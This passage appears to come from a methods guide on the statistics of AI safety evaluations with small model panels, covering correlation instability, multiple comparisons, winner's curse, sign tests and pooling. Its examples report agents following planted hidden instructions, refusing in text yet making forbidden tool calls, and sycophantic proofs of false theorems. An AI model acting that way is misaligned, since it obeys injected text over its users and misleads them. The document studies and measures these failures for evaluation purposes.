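Wang and colleagues published results from both before and after they added models to their panel. With seven models, specificity on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm had a rank correlation of −0.64, so models that were better at recognising harmless records seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. Three other ways of scoring R-Judge gave correlations between −0.29 and −0.05, so changing the metric did not restore the apparent trade-off.

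Sampling error is enough to explain the change. The Bonett-Wright interval for −0.64 with seven models runs from −0.95 to 0.31, which includes 0.02, and the result was never significant. Wang and colleagues also drew random sets of seven from the 18 models, and a quarter of these sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in size. Completely unrelated scores would do this about as often, since a correlation of 0.5 across seven models has a p-value of about 0.25. (The match is rough, because the random sets overlap.)

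The chance of such a correlation between unrelated scores falls to 14% with ten models, 6% with 15 and 3% with 18. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) chose 15 models partly because Perlitz and colleagues recommend at least ten for comparing benchmarks. The paper fairly describes 15 as enough to distinguish strong agreement from little or none, which is a more modest aim than measuring the correlation.

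The second early finding is harder to attribute to chance. R-Judge specificity correlated with MMLU at 0.85 in the first nine models but at 0.16 in 20 models. The first correlation was significant, and its confidence interval, from 0.31 to 0.98, excludes the later value. If the true correlation were 0.16, fewer than 1% of random nine-model panels would reach 0.85.

Wang and colleagues examined many correlations, so finding one that is extreme by chance is less surprising than this figure suggests. The first nine models may also have differed from those added later. The researchers also replaced developers' reported MMLU scores with their own measurements during the project, so some scores may have changed as models were added. The published figures are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

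### When a correlation settles down

Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013), in *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, recalculated a correlation from an online personality study after adding each participant in the order they took part. It was 0.69 after 20 people and 0.26 after 274.

They then simulated 100,000 such sequences for each of several true correlations. Around each true value they set a corridor of acceptable error, and they recorded the sample size after which the running correlation never left the corridor again. For a corridor of ±0.1, 80% of the sequences had settled by these sizes:

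| True correlation | Observations, corridor ±0.1 | Observations, corridor ±0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 212 | 51 |
| 0.5 | 143 | 34 |
| 0.7 | 65 | 20 |

The second column of sizes uses the wider corridor. Its last entry, 20, is the smallest sample size in the simulations. Schönbrodt and Perugini concluded that typical personality research needs close to 250 people.

The original code was meant to set the corridor on Fisher's scale but mistakenly used the ordinary correlation scale. The corrected code, which nicebread published in *corEvol*, reproduces the original table almost exactly when the corridor is set on the ordinary scale. On Fisher's scale, a corridor of ±0.1 requires about 260 observations, regardless of the true correlation.

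The minimum of 250 observations comes from an unusually strict requirement that the estimate stay inside the corridor at every later sample size. People sometimes apply it to any study of correlations, but most studies report only once. If the true correlation is 0.5, a study that reports once needs about 94 observations for an 80% chance of an estimate within 0.1 of the truth. With ten models, the chance of being within 0.1 is 28%, and the chance of being within 0.2 is 54%.

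### Chance, or a different population of models?

In July 2026, Wang and colleagues enlarged their panel again, this time for the tests that require no tools. The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks was −0.44 in the original 21 models and −0.16 in the enlarged panel of 40. The interval for the change runs from −0.25 to +0.78, which includes zero, so these results don't establish that newer models depart from the earlier pattern.

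The enlarged panel contains the original one, so comparing the two partly compares the old models with themselves. A cleaner check compares the old models with the added ones. On a common capability scale, the correlation was −0.45 in the 21 old models and +0.07 in the 19 new ones. For two separate panels, the test statistic is

(artanh(r₁) − artanh(r₂)) / √((1 + r₁²/2)/(n₁ − 3) + (1 + r₂²/2)/(n₂ − 3))

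for rank correlations. (For Pearson's r, leave out the r²/2 terms.) Here it is 1.58 in size, with a p-value of about 0.11. The gap of 0.52 looks large, but reliably detecting a gap of that size would take about 57 models in each group.

Before adding the last 13 models, Wang and colleagues recorded a prediction that the correlation for the whole panel would be between −0.20 and +0.25, with an interval that excluded −0.44. The estimate fell in the predicted range, but its interval, from −0.54 to 0.22, included −0.44. They also checked whether a different mix of developers explained the change. Random sets of 21 models with the original mix had a median correlation of −0.17, so the mix alone did not explain it. The remaining possibilities are chance and a real difference between newer and older models.

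Other evidence does point to a real difference between groups of models. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues reworded the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks in five ways and tested whether 34 models kept giving the same answers. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were less consistent (a correlation of −0.51), but among larger models they were more consistent (0.79).

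These correlations count each model once per benchmark, and the larger group has only eight or nine models, so the published p-values are too small. But the gap between −0.51 and 0.79 is so wide that it would probably not be due to chance even if each model were counted only once.

The number of very weak models in the panel may also explain why the correlation changes. Six of the weakest models scored between 22% and 27% on every benchmark, about what a model would get by always choosing the same option, which would make it consistent but mostly wrong. The overall correlation therefore depends on how many such models are included. Adding more weak and stronger models would give a precise average of two opposite patterns, so a scatter plot would be more informative than any single correlation.

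### A large panel can mislead too

Correlations can reverse even when the smaller panel has far more than ten models. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) analysed the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores downloadable models on six benchmarks. In a subset of 188 models, scores on MATH (competition mathematics) and MuSR (multi-step reasoning about stories) had a rank correlation of −0.64 (interval −0.71 to −0.54). Across all 4,576 models, the correlation was about +0.5.

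Sampling error could not plausibly have caused this reversal. The subset included only models with public scores for every subtask, and it over-represented well-known models. Its narrow interval describes models selected that way well, but does not apply to the rest of the leaderboard.

Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to the mix of model sizes, but their figures only partly support this. After they adjusted for size, the correlation was still −0.63 in the subset and +0.32 in the 3,502 models whose size they could determine. Something else about the selection must also matter, and they suggest differences in training style as one possibility.

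Selecting models on both scores can reverse the correlation between them, even without any difference in training. Suppose two scores are normally distributed with a correlation of +0.5 across 4,576 models, and a website lists only the 188 models with the highest average of the two. Within that list, the correlation would be roughly −0.45, because a model that did poorly on one test must have done very well on the other to make the list. Selecting on capability alone weakens the correlation but does not reverse it, as the section on choosing the models explains.

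The same thing could happen in a safety study that draws its panel from models "known for being capable and safe", and doubling the size of such a panel would narrow the confidence interval around the wrong correlation.

### Trying many metrics and model lists

If none of the tested effects exist, the chance that at least one of k independent tests is significant at the 0.05 level is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 23% for five tests and 64% for 20.

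The strongest result usually gets the headline. If a team tests ten models and correlates capability with 20 safety metrics that are unrelated to it and to one another, the largest of the 20 correlations will be about 0.67 or more in size half of the time. Real safety metrics are usually related to one another, so false alarms tend to occur together. This lowers the chance of getting any false alarm at the 5% significance level, but the expected number is still one per 20 metrics.

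A team can run this many tests without noticing. Wang and colleagues' appendix gives four ways to score R-Judge. After adjusting for capability, they found these correlations with avoiding blackmail and leaks, all in the same 18 models:

| R-Judge metric | Adjusted correlation |
|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.41 |
| Balanced accuracy | +0.19 |
| F1 (official) | −0.29 |
| Recall (share of unsafe records caught) | −0.46 |

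None of the correlations is significant, but a team that looked only at specificity could have reported a promising positive one, and a team that looked only at recall could have reported a worrying negative one. Four metrics, three outside measures and two versions of the panel would already give 24 correlations to choose from.

Researchers have even more choice over which models to include. There are 31,824 ways to pick seven of the 18 models, so roughly 8,000 of those panels would have shown a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm. Few researchers would search through the panels deliberately, but one who drops a model for odd formatting, another for its age and a third because it is "not really a frontier model" is still choosing among them. That researcher is also more likely to stop dropping models when the result looks sensible.

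### The winner's curse

Picking the best model from a leaderboard causes the same kind of overestimate as picking the strongest correlation. The top model is probably good, but it probably also had some luck with the questions. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this "winner's curse" on 14 benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, their method works as follows:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the benchmark's 500, allowing repeats, and rank all the models on that draw.
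2. Take the top model's score in the draw and subtract its score on all 500 tasks.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the differences, and multiply by √(268/500) to allow for the smaller number of tasks.

The two tied leaders among 173 entries scored 79.2%, which the method lowered by 0.9 points, while other resampling schemes lowered it by 1.1 to 1.2 points. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in a leading group whose order could not be determined from the benchmark. Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was largest on a test with only 50 tasks.

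To check the method, they ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The winner's average overstatement had a typical size of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. The correction accounts only for luck in the choice of tasks, not for variation between runs or for models that saw the questions in training.

A safety study that names "the safest of ten models" has the same problem. Suppose all ten are equally safe and each score has an independent standard error of 3.2 points, as in the earlier example with 200 items per model. The top score will be about 4.9 points too high on average. Here, using four times as many items would halve the overstatement.

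### Plans, corrections and exploratory work

The best protection is to fix the panel and the analysis in advance, as the section on choosing the models describes, and to name one main correlation. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether AI can predict the effects of changes to a company, is a good example. It compared how 12 models ranked on the benchmark with how they ranked on real changes. The comparison met all five criteria set in advance, and the researchers labelled a sixth check as a later addition. The rank correlation was 0.92, with a Bonett-Wright interval from 0.67 to 0.98, so even 12 models provide good evidence of strong agreement. Without two changes at US banks, the correlation falls to 0.73, so the result depends on which changes are included.

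A study that needs several tests can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, as when comparing pairs of models. With 20 tests and ten models, a correlation must then be at least about 0.84 in absolute value to be significant, and the power to detect a true correlation of 0.7 falls from 63% to roughly 20%. Holm's method loses slightly less power. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is above its threshold.

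A permutation test can account for relations between metrics. The team keeps each model's safety scores together, shuffles only the capability scores among the models, and records the largest of the 20 correlations after each shuffle. An observed correlation is significant if it exceeds 95% of those maxima. When the metrics overlap heavily, this threshold is lower than Bonferroni's.

A correction for multiple comparisons doesn't work if the team counts only the tests it chose to publish. The report should therefore list every metric, model list and scoring rule the team tried, with the correlation for each.

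Some researchers object that these rules would prevent unexpected discoveries. Gelman and Carlin similarly argue that researchers can't reasonably be expected to plan every analysis in advance, because finding unexpected patterns is an important part of data analysis. This is a good reason to allow exploratory work and to label it clearly. Wang and colleagues call all their analyses exploratory, so readers know to treat the adjusted correlation of +0.41 for R-Judge specificity that way. When they extended that analysis to 25 models, the correlation fell to +0.23, below the threshold of 0.30 they had set for continuing, and they ran R-Judge on no further models.

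A promising exploratory result needs to be tested on new models alone, not on a pool that includes the models used to find it. If the correlation is 0.65 in the first ten models and 0.3 in the next ten, the pooled value will be a little under 0.5, assuming the two groups have similar averages and spreads. The 0.3 is the better estimate because nobody selected it for being large, although it is still very imprecise.

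## Claims that ten models can support

Ten models can support any claim about those ten models that rests on good measurements, and a few claims about a wider class of models. They are too few to rule out a correlation, or to show what causes one or whether it will hold for future models.

### Descriptions, examples and counterexamples

The strength of the evidence for a claim such as "model A refused 70% of these requests and model B refused 62%" depends on the number of test items, not the number of models. A single model is enough to show that a behaviour occurs or to refute a claim about all models.

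In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools for handling sensitive records and used a fixed rule to identify forbidden tool calls. All six models sometimes refused a request in text but carried it out with a forbidden tool call. This happened 219 times even when the system prompt (the standing instructions an agent receives) told them to check authorisation first. A refusal in text therefore does not guarantee safe action.

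In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) give a counterexample to another general claim. They turned 501 mathematics competition problems into false statements, asked eleven models to prove them, and counted a model as sycophantic whenever it tried to prove a false statement without detecting the flaw. They also measured how many of the original problems each model could solve.

DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 48.7% of the original problems and Qwen3-4B solved 33.6%, but DeepSeek-V3.1 was also more sycophantic (70.1% against 55.5%). Each gap is about 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. This pair refutes the claim that a more capable model is always less sycophantic. It does not refute a general tendency, and across the eleven models, the more capable ones did tend to be less sycophantic, with a correlation of −0.68.

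A very strong correlation across ten models can also support a claim about a wider class of models. An observed correlation of 0.9 has a confidence interval from 0.62 to 0.98, so the true correlation is probably strong too. The observed correlation across ten unrelated models must be at least 0.86 to show that the true correlation is above 0.5.

When a named model produces no harmful outputs at all, the number of prompts limits the claim. Kaur measures the strength of such a result with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result under one failure rate divided by its probability under another. For 520 prompts without a failure, comparing a rate of 1% with a rate of 0.5% gives

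(0.99/0.995)^520 = 0.07

so the result favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. Comparing 0.1% with 0.05% gives 0.77, which is almost no evidence either way. A tenfold shift towards the lower of those two rates would require about 4,600 prompts without a failure.

### When all ten models agree

Suppose that a team draws ten unrelated models at random from a wider class, and all ten show a behaviour. If a share s of the class shows it, the probability of this result is s¹⁰. The lower end of the exact 95% interval is the share for which that probability is only 2.5%:

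s = 0.025^(1/10) = 0.69

At least 69% of the class therefore probably shows the behaviour. If none of the ten models shows it, the upper bound is 31%. The bound rises slowly with more models:

| Models, all showing the behaviour | Lower bound on the share of the class |
|---|---|
| 5 | 48% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 36 | 90% |

One exception weakens the claim considerably. If nine of ten models show the behaviour, the interval runs from 55% to almost 100%.

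*AURA-Eval* (2026) tested 20 models on tasks where there was a safe way to do what the user asked and on tasks where there was none. All 20 acted unsafely more often when there was no safe way, and the confidence interval for each model's increase excluded zero. If the 20 were unrelated random draws, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar models that show this pattern would run from 83% to 100%.

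These bounds are weaker when models are related. If ten models come from five developers and each developer's models always behave alike, there are only five independent results, and the lower bound falls from 69% to 48%.

The team also needs to define "shows the behaviour" before testing, for example as a failure rate above 5%. Almost any model may fail once if given enough prompts, and a model that never failed on 100 prompts might fail at least once in the next thousand.

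### Changing something within each model

A correlation across models compares systems that differ in size, training data, age and developer. If researchers instead test each model twice and change only one thing between the tests, the model's stable characteristics cancel out in the difference between its two scores. Ten models then provide ten repetitions of the same experiment.

In the *BrokenMath* panel, comparing each model with itself gives a more precise result than correlating scores across models. The correlation across the eleven models is −0.68, with a Fisher interval from −0.91 to −0.14. Petrov and colleagues also split the proof problems for each model into those whose original version it could solve and those it could not. All eleven models were more sycophantic on the problems they could not solve, by 2.3 to 27.7 percentage points. The average gap was 17.6 points, with a 95%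 interval from 11.6 to 23.6.

This comparison controls for differences between models but not between problems. The problems a model fails to solve are harder, and their false versions may be harder to spot for other reasons. A stronger design keeps the problems the same and changes only the prompt, the tools or the training.

The simplest analysis of such a design is the sign test, which counts how many models changed in each direction. If the intervention has no effect, each model is equally likely to go up or down, so the two-sided p-value for ten changes in the same direction is

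2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 0.002

For nine out of ten it is 2 × (1 + 10)/2¹⁰ = 0.021, and for eight out of ten it is 0.11.

A two-sided sign test needs at least six models to reach significance at the 0.05 level. In *MIRA* (2026), a test of medical answers in two languages, a prompt with added guidance improved one metric in all five models and another in four of the five. The sign test gives p-values of 0.06 and 0.38, so even the improvement in all five models is not significant.

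The sign test leaves out models whose scores do not change, which lowers its power. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) omitted two Claude models from one before-and-after chart because both already had the top safety score. If two of ten models start at the top score and the other eight improve, the p-value is 0.008, compared with 0.002 if all ten improve. The report should still list both models, since the intervention could not have raised their scores.

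A paired t-test uses the size of each change as well as its direction. With ten models and roughly normal changes, it has 80% power to detect an average change about as large as the standard deviation of the changes. The sign test has only about 51% power for the same effect, but an extreme value cannot distort it.

The unit of analysis must match the claim here too. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) compared trained models on ten prompts, running each prompt at least 240 times per model. To compare two models overall, it used a paired t-test on the ten per-prompt differences in their rates, because repeated runs of ten prompts are not 2,460 independent observations. For the same reason, a claim about differences across ten models should treat each model as one observation, even if each answers hundreds of prompts.

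### A worked example with ten models

In this invented study, ten agents each face 500 hidden instructions with their normal system prompt and the same 500 with an added warning. The table shows the share of these instructions that each agent followed.

| Model | Before (%) | After (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 30 | 12 |
| B | 35 | 31 | 4 |
| C | 58 | 39 | 19 |
| D | 24 | 17 | 7 |
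| E | 47 | 36 | 11 |
| F | 31 | 33 | −2 |
| G | 65 | 48 | 17 |
| H | 19 | 13 | 6 |
| I | 52 | 38 | 14 |
| J | 28 | 20 | 8 |

1. Average the falls: 96/10 = 9.6 percentage points.
2. Calculate their standard deviation, which is 6.3 points.
3. Divide by √10 to get the standard error, 2.0 points.
4. Multiply by 2.262, the small-sample value for ten models, to get a margin of 4.5 points.

The 95% confidence interval for the average fall is 5.1 to 14.1 points. The paired t-test gives a p-value of about 0.001 and the sign test gives 0.021. If the team had tested ten models without the warning and ten different ones with it, the same scores would have given an interval from about −3 to 22 points, which includes zero.

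The average says little about any single new model. A prediction interval for the next model also includes the variation between models:

9.6 ± 2.262 × 6.3 × √(1 + 1/10) = −5.4 to 24.6

A similar model might therefore become a few points worse or improve by almost 25 points. A developer who plans to use the warning on a model should still test it on that model.

Model F rose by 2 points, but its margin of error is about 6, so the data do not show that the warning harmed it. A significant fall in model A and a non-significant change in model F also would not prove that the warning affects them differently. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) avoids this problem by estimating the difference between two models' changes directly. In one comparison, a prompt change raised a measure of agreement by 0.014 for Claude and 0.080 for GPT,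 but the interval for the difference ran from −0.172 to 0.045, which includes zero.

The falls correlate with the starting rates at 0.80, but this doesn't establish that the warning helps the worst models most. Each fall is calculated from the starting rate, so a first score that is high by chance also produces a larger fall. The team could avoid this by using a separate run to measure the starting rate, though the comparison would still have only ten data points.

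The team controls which prompt each model receives, so the design supports a causal claim about these ten models if nothing else changes. The team should alternate the two prompts within the same few days, in case a provider updates a model. A third condition with an equally long but irrelevant message would show whether the warning's content matters.

Related models, such as two from the same developer, are less of a problem for the significance test than for a correlation. If the warning has no effect on any model, the measured changes are only noise, which is normally independent even between related models. But the confidence interval for the average effect across a wider class of models still assumes that the sampled models are unrelated.

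### Two published before-and-after studies

Cartagena and Teixeira used this design in February 2026. They tested each of six models on the same scenarios, with a neutral system prompt and with a safety reminder. The table shows how often each model made no forbidden tool call, based on roughly 750 interactions per cell.

| Model | Neutral (%) | Safety reminder (%) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
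| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 42 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 17 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 34 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 37 |

All six models improved, which gives a sign-test p-value of 0.03. The average rise is 28 points, with a confidence interval from 16 to 40. Six models are enough for a clear result here because the average rise is about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the rises.

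The reminder reduced forbidden calls, but this does not show that the models became better at recognising forbidden actions. An agent that calls no tools counts as safe, and much of DeepSeek's improvement came from making fewer calls of any kind. In interactions with at least one tool call, its rate rose only from 14% to 19%.

A third prompt encouraged the agents to use their tools. Five models became less safe, while DeepSeek's safety rate rose from 21% to 50%, again largely because it used tools less. The average change was −2 points, so reporting only the average would have hidden these opposite responses.

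In *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026) ran a similar but much larger test. Twenty models made about 10 million simulated clinical decisions, with or without a short reminder to verify or escalate unsafe instructions. Harmful outputs fell from 16.6% to 10.1%, a difference of 6.5 percentage points with a reported interval from 6.4 to 6.5.

That interval is so narrow because it treats every output as independent, and it is not suitable for predicting the effect on other models. If the 20 models' own reductions averaged 6.5 points with a standard deviation of 6, the interval for the average reduction across models of this kind would run from about 3.7 to 9.3. The reduction was also 3.4 points in invented cases but 22.1 in cases based on real hospital discharge notes, so the overall figure depends on the mix of cases.

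### Hierarchical models

Hierarchical models, another name for the mixed models that Keller and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores, can also estimate the effect of an intervention. For a before-and-after study, a typical version is

log-odds of failure = average + model + item + (average effect + model's own effect) × condition

where the condition is 0 before the intervention and 1 after it. The "model" and "item" terms allow for weak models and difficult items. The model's own effect allows the intervention to work better in some models than in others.

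Without that last term, the analysis assumes that the intervention changes the log-odds equally in every model, and the interval again becomes too narrow for claims about new models. Omar and colleagues fitted a mixed model with model identity as a random effect. As described, this lets baseline rates differ between models, but it is unclear whether the reminder's effect can also vary.

In the invented study, the falls have a variance of 39.8 (in squared points). If the two runs' errors are independent, about 8.4 of this comes from the limited number of prompts and the other 31.4 from real differences between models. Unlimited prompts would reduce the standard error of the average fall from 2.0 to √(31.4/10) = 1.8 points. Doubling the number of models instead would reduce it to 1.4.

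Hierarchical models also improve the estimates for individual models by pulling extreme results towards the average. Here each model's estimate is 79% (31.4/39.8) as far from the average as its raw result, so the estimate for model F changes from a rise of 2 points to a fall of about 0.5. This adjustment is sensible if the ten models are similar enough that results from some help estimate the others, but the report should also give the raw change.

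Item-level data can show patterns that are not visible in averages. NIST describes two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. Repeated answers to the same question were more consistent on the task about simple tables than on the one about logical arguments, but scores also varied more from question to question. This information helps a team decide whether to add questions or run the same ones more times, but it does not increase the number of models.

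### Comparisons within one lineage

Models from one lineage share much of their training, so comparing them avoids many of the differences that complicate a mixed panel. Merrill and colleagues compared ten OpenAI models, but those models still differed in several ways at once. The same paper included a more controlled comparison of four Llama 3.1 models, using the base and instruction-tuned versions at both 70 and 405 billion parameters.

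All four models forecast the same 100 simulated epidemics, in which cases grow quickly and then fall. At the longest horizon, larger size and further training both made the forecasts worse, and the two effects reinforced each other. Further training increased the forecast error at least tenfold in 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one.

The 100 paired forecasts provide good evidence about these four models, although four models are too few to support a correlation. All four come from one lineage, so the study is a single case for any claim about how size and training affect AI models in general. The further training also combined several techniques, so the comparison cannot show which one caused the damage.

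### Pooling several small panels

Several small studies can together estimate a correlation more precisely than any of them could alone. If no model appears in more than one study, a simple method is to average the correlations on Fisher's z scale, weighting each by n − 3, where n is the number of models in that study. The standard error of the average on that scale is one divided by the square root of the sum of the weights.

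Suppose three studies of ten models each find correlations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. On Fisher's scale these are 0.203, 0.549 and 0.693, with an average of 0.482 and a standard error of 1/√21 = 0.218. The pooled correlation is 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.72. This calculation assumes that the three studies estimate the same true correlation, which is doubtful if they use different safety metrics. Three studies are too few to measure how much the true correlations vary.

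Shared models reduce the gain. If two panels of ten share m models, with nearly the same scores in both, their estimates correlate at about m/10.

| Models shared by each pair of studies | 95% interval for the pooled correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 to 0.72 |
| Five of ten | −0.12 to 0.80 |
| All ten | −0.25 to 0.84 |

Three studies of the same ten models provide little more information about other models than one does. Overlap is common because researchers tend to test the same well-known systems.

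*Safety-Oriented Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Risk-Based Management* tested three models on cases of abnormal cervical screening. A prompt containing medical guidelines raised the share of answers without a major unsafe error from 95.6% to 100% for GPT-5.3, from 80% to 98.9% for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 58.9% to 75% for DeepSeek V3.2. Combined with Cartagena and Teixeira's results, all nine results are improvements, but DeepSeek V3.2 appears in both studies. Counting that model once leaves eight models and a sign-test p-value of 0.008, and counting each of the seven developers once gives 0.016.

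Averaging the improvements would make little sense, because one study measured forbidden tool calls and the other measured medical errors. The best way to pool the studies is to merge the item-level data, match models by exact version and analyse each model once.

### "Safety is independent of capability"

A comparison of ten models cannot show that safety is independent of capability, because even an observed correlation of zero has a 90% confidence interval from −0.55 to 0.55.

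A claim of this kind needs the equivalence test introduced in the section on setting the number of models. With limits of ±0.3, the test consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against correlations of 0.3 or more and one against correlations of −0.3 or less. Both must be significant. On Fisher's scale, this means that

(artanh(0.3) − |artanh(r)|) × √(n − 3) ≥ 1.645

which is the same as requiring the 90% interval to lie between −0.3 and 0.3.

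For ten models and an observed correlation of zero, the left side is 0.310 × 2.646 = 0.82, far below 1.645. Setting r to zero and solving for n gives

n = 3 + (1.645/0.310)² = 31.2

so at least 32 models are needed even when the estimate is exactly zero. This is a bare minimum. With 32 models, the test succeeds only if the observed correlation is within about 0.004 of zero, which would happen less than 2% of the time even if the true correlation were zero. The earlier figure of 93 models is for an 80% chance of success.

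Paired designs can support a claim of no meaningful change with far fewer models. Suppose that the team behind the warning also wants to show that it does not reduce success on ordinary tasks, and decides in advance that an average change of less than 3 points is negligible. If success falls by an average of 0.5 points across ten models, with a standard deviation of 3, the 90% interval for the change is

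−0.5 ± 1.833 × 3/√10 = −2.2 to 1.2

This lies within the 3-point limits, so the study supports the claim for the average model.

### Causes, forecasts and rankings

A correlation across models does not show that capability causes safety or danger, no matter how many models are compared. More capable models also tend to be newer, and their developers may have trained them differently for safety. Interventions provide better evidence. When Petrov and colleagues told models to check that a problem was correct before solving it, DeepSeek-V3.1's sycophancy rate fell by 34.4 points. The model itself had not changed, so a lack of mathematical ability cannot fully explain its high original rate.

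Forecasts for more capable models are even less certain. Suppose ten models have safety scores with an average of 70%, a standard deviation of 15 points, and a correlation of 0.5 with capability. For a new model two standard deviations above average in capability, the fitted line predicts a safety score of 85%, with a 95% prediction interval from about 45% to beyond the maximum of 100%. This calculation assumes that the linear trend continues and that developers keep training models in the same way.

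Ten models are also too few to rank safety metrics finely by their correlation with capability. Even correlations of 0.7 and 0.2 may not be distinguishable (see the section on comparing metrics). Researchers can list the observed correlations, but they should not call one metric "more independent of capability" than another unless the confidence interval for the difference between the two correlations excludes zero.

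### Should small panels report correlations at all?

One view is that a study of ten models should publish no correlation, because doing so may do more harm than good. With ten models, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.86. Readers remember the correlation but forget the interval, and later papers may cite it without mentioning the sample size.

The opposing view is that an imprecise estimate is still evidence and should be published, because if teams report only the correlations that look impressive, the published correlations will be stronger on average than the true ones. If ten teams each tested ten different models and all published their results, a pooled correlation of 0.3 would have a confidence interval from about 0.08 to 0.50. There may not be 100 suitable unrelated models, but complete results from partly overlapping sets of models are still more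 useful than selected results.

The second view is stronger, as long as the presentation matches the evidence. The results should include a planned correlation with its interval and a scatter plot, whether or not it is significant. The correlation belongs in the title or abstract only if the whole interval supports the statement made there. With about five models, the individual scores and the plot are usually enough. The interval would be very wide (−0.68 to 0.96 for an observed correlation of 0.5), and readers can calculate it from the scores.

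### Reporting the results

A report on a small panel should include the following:

- The type of claim, with the names of the models or a definition of the wider class.
- Each model's exact version, developer, lineage and test date, and the reason for every exclusion.
- The number of models, the effective number and the number of items, stated separately.
- Every model's scores, with item-level results if possible.
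- The main estimate with its 95% interval, the method used to calculate it, and the results with each model and each developer left out.
- For a before-and-after study, each model's change and the number of models that improved, worsened or stayed the same.
- For a null result, the effects that the interval rules out and the smallest effect the study could reliably have detected.
- Every metric, scoring rule and model list the team tried, with a note of which ones it planned in advance.

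Failure rates can be calculated per prompt or per response, and the two need to be kept separate. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The confidence interval for the share of prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the test sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response.

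Cartagena and Teixeira word a null result well. They found no sign that blocking forbidden tool calls discouraged agents from attempting them, but they do not conclude that no deterrent effect exists. They note that the study could reliably detect only changes of about 10 to 13 points.

The table rewrites three overclaims using results from this section.

| Overclaim | Supported version |
|---|---|
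| "More capable models are less sycophantic." | "Among these eleven models, those that solved more problems tended to be less sycophantic (r = −0.68, 95% interval −0.91 to −0.14 if the models are unrelated). DeepSeek-V3.1 was a clear exception." |
| "Safety is independent of capability." | "We observed no correlation across ten models (r = 0.00, 90% interval −0.55 to 0.55). A moderate correlation in either direction remains possible." |
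| "The warning protects AI agents from hidden instructions." | "With the warning, nine of ten agents followed fewer hidden instructions. The average fall was 9.6 points (95% interval 5.1 to 14.1), but every agent still followed at least 13% of them." |
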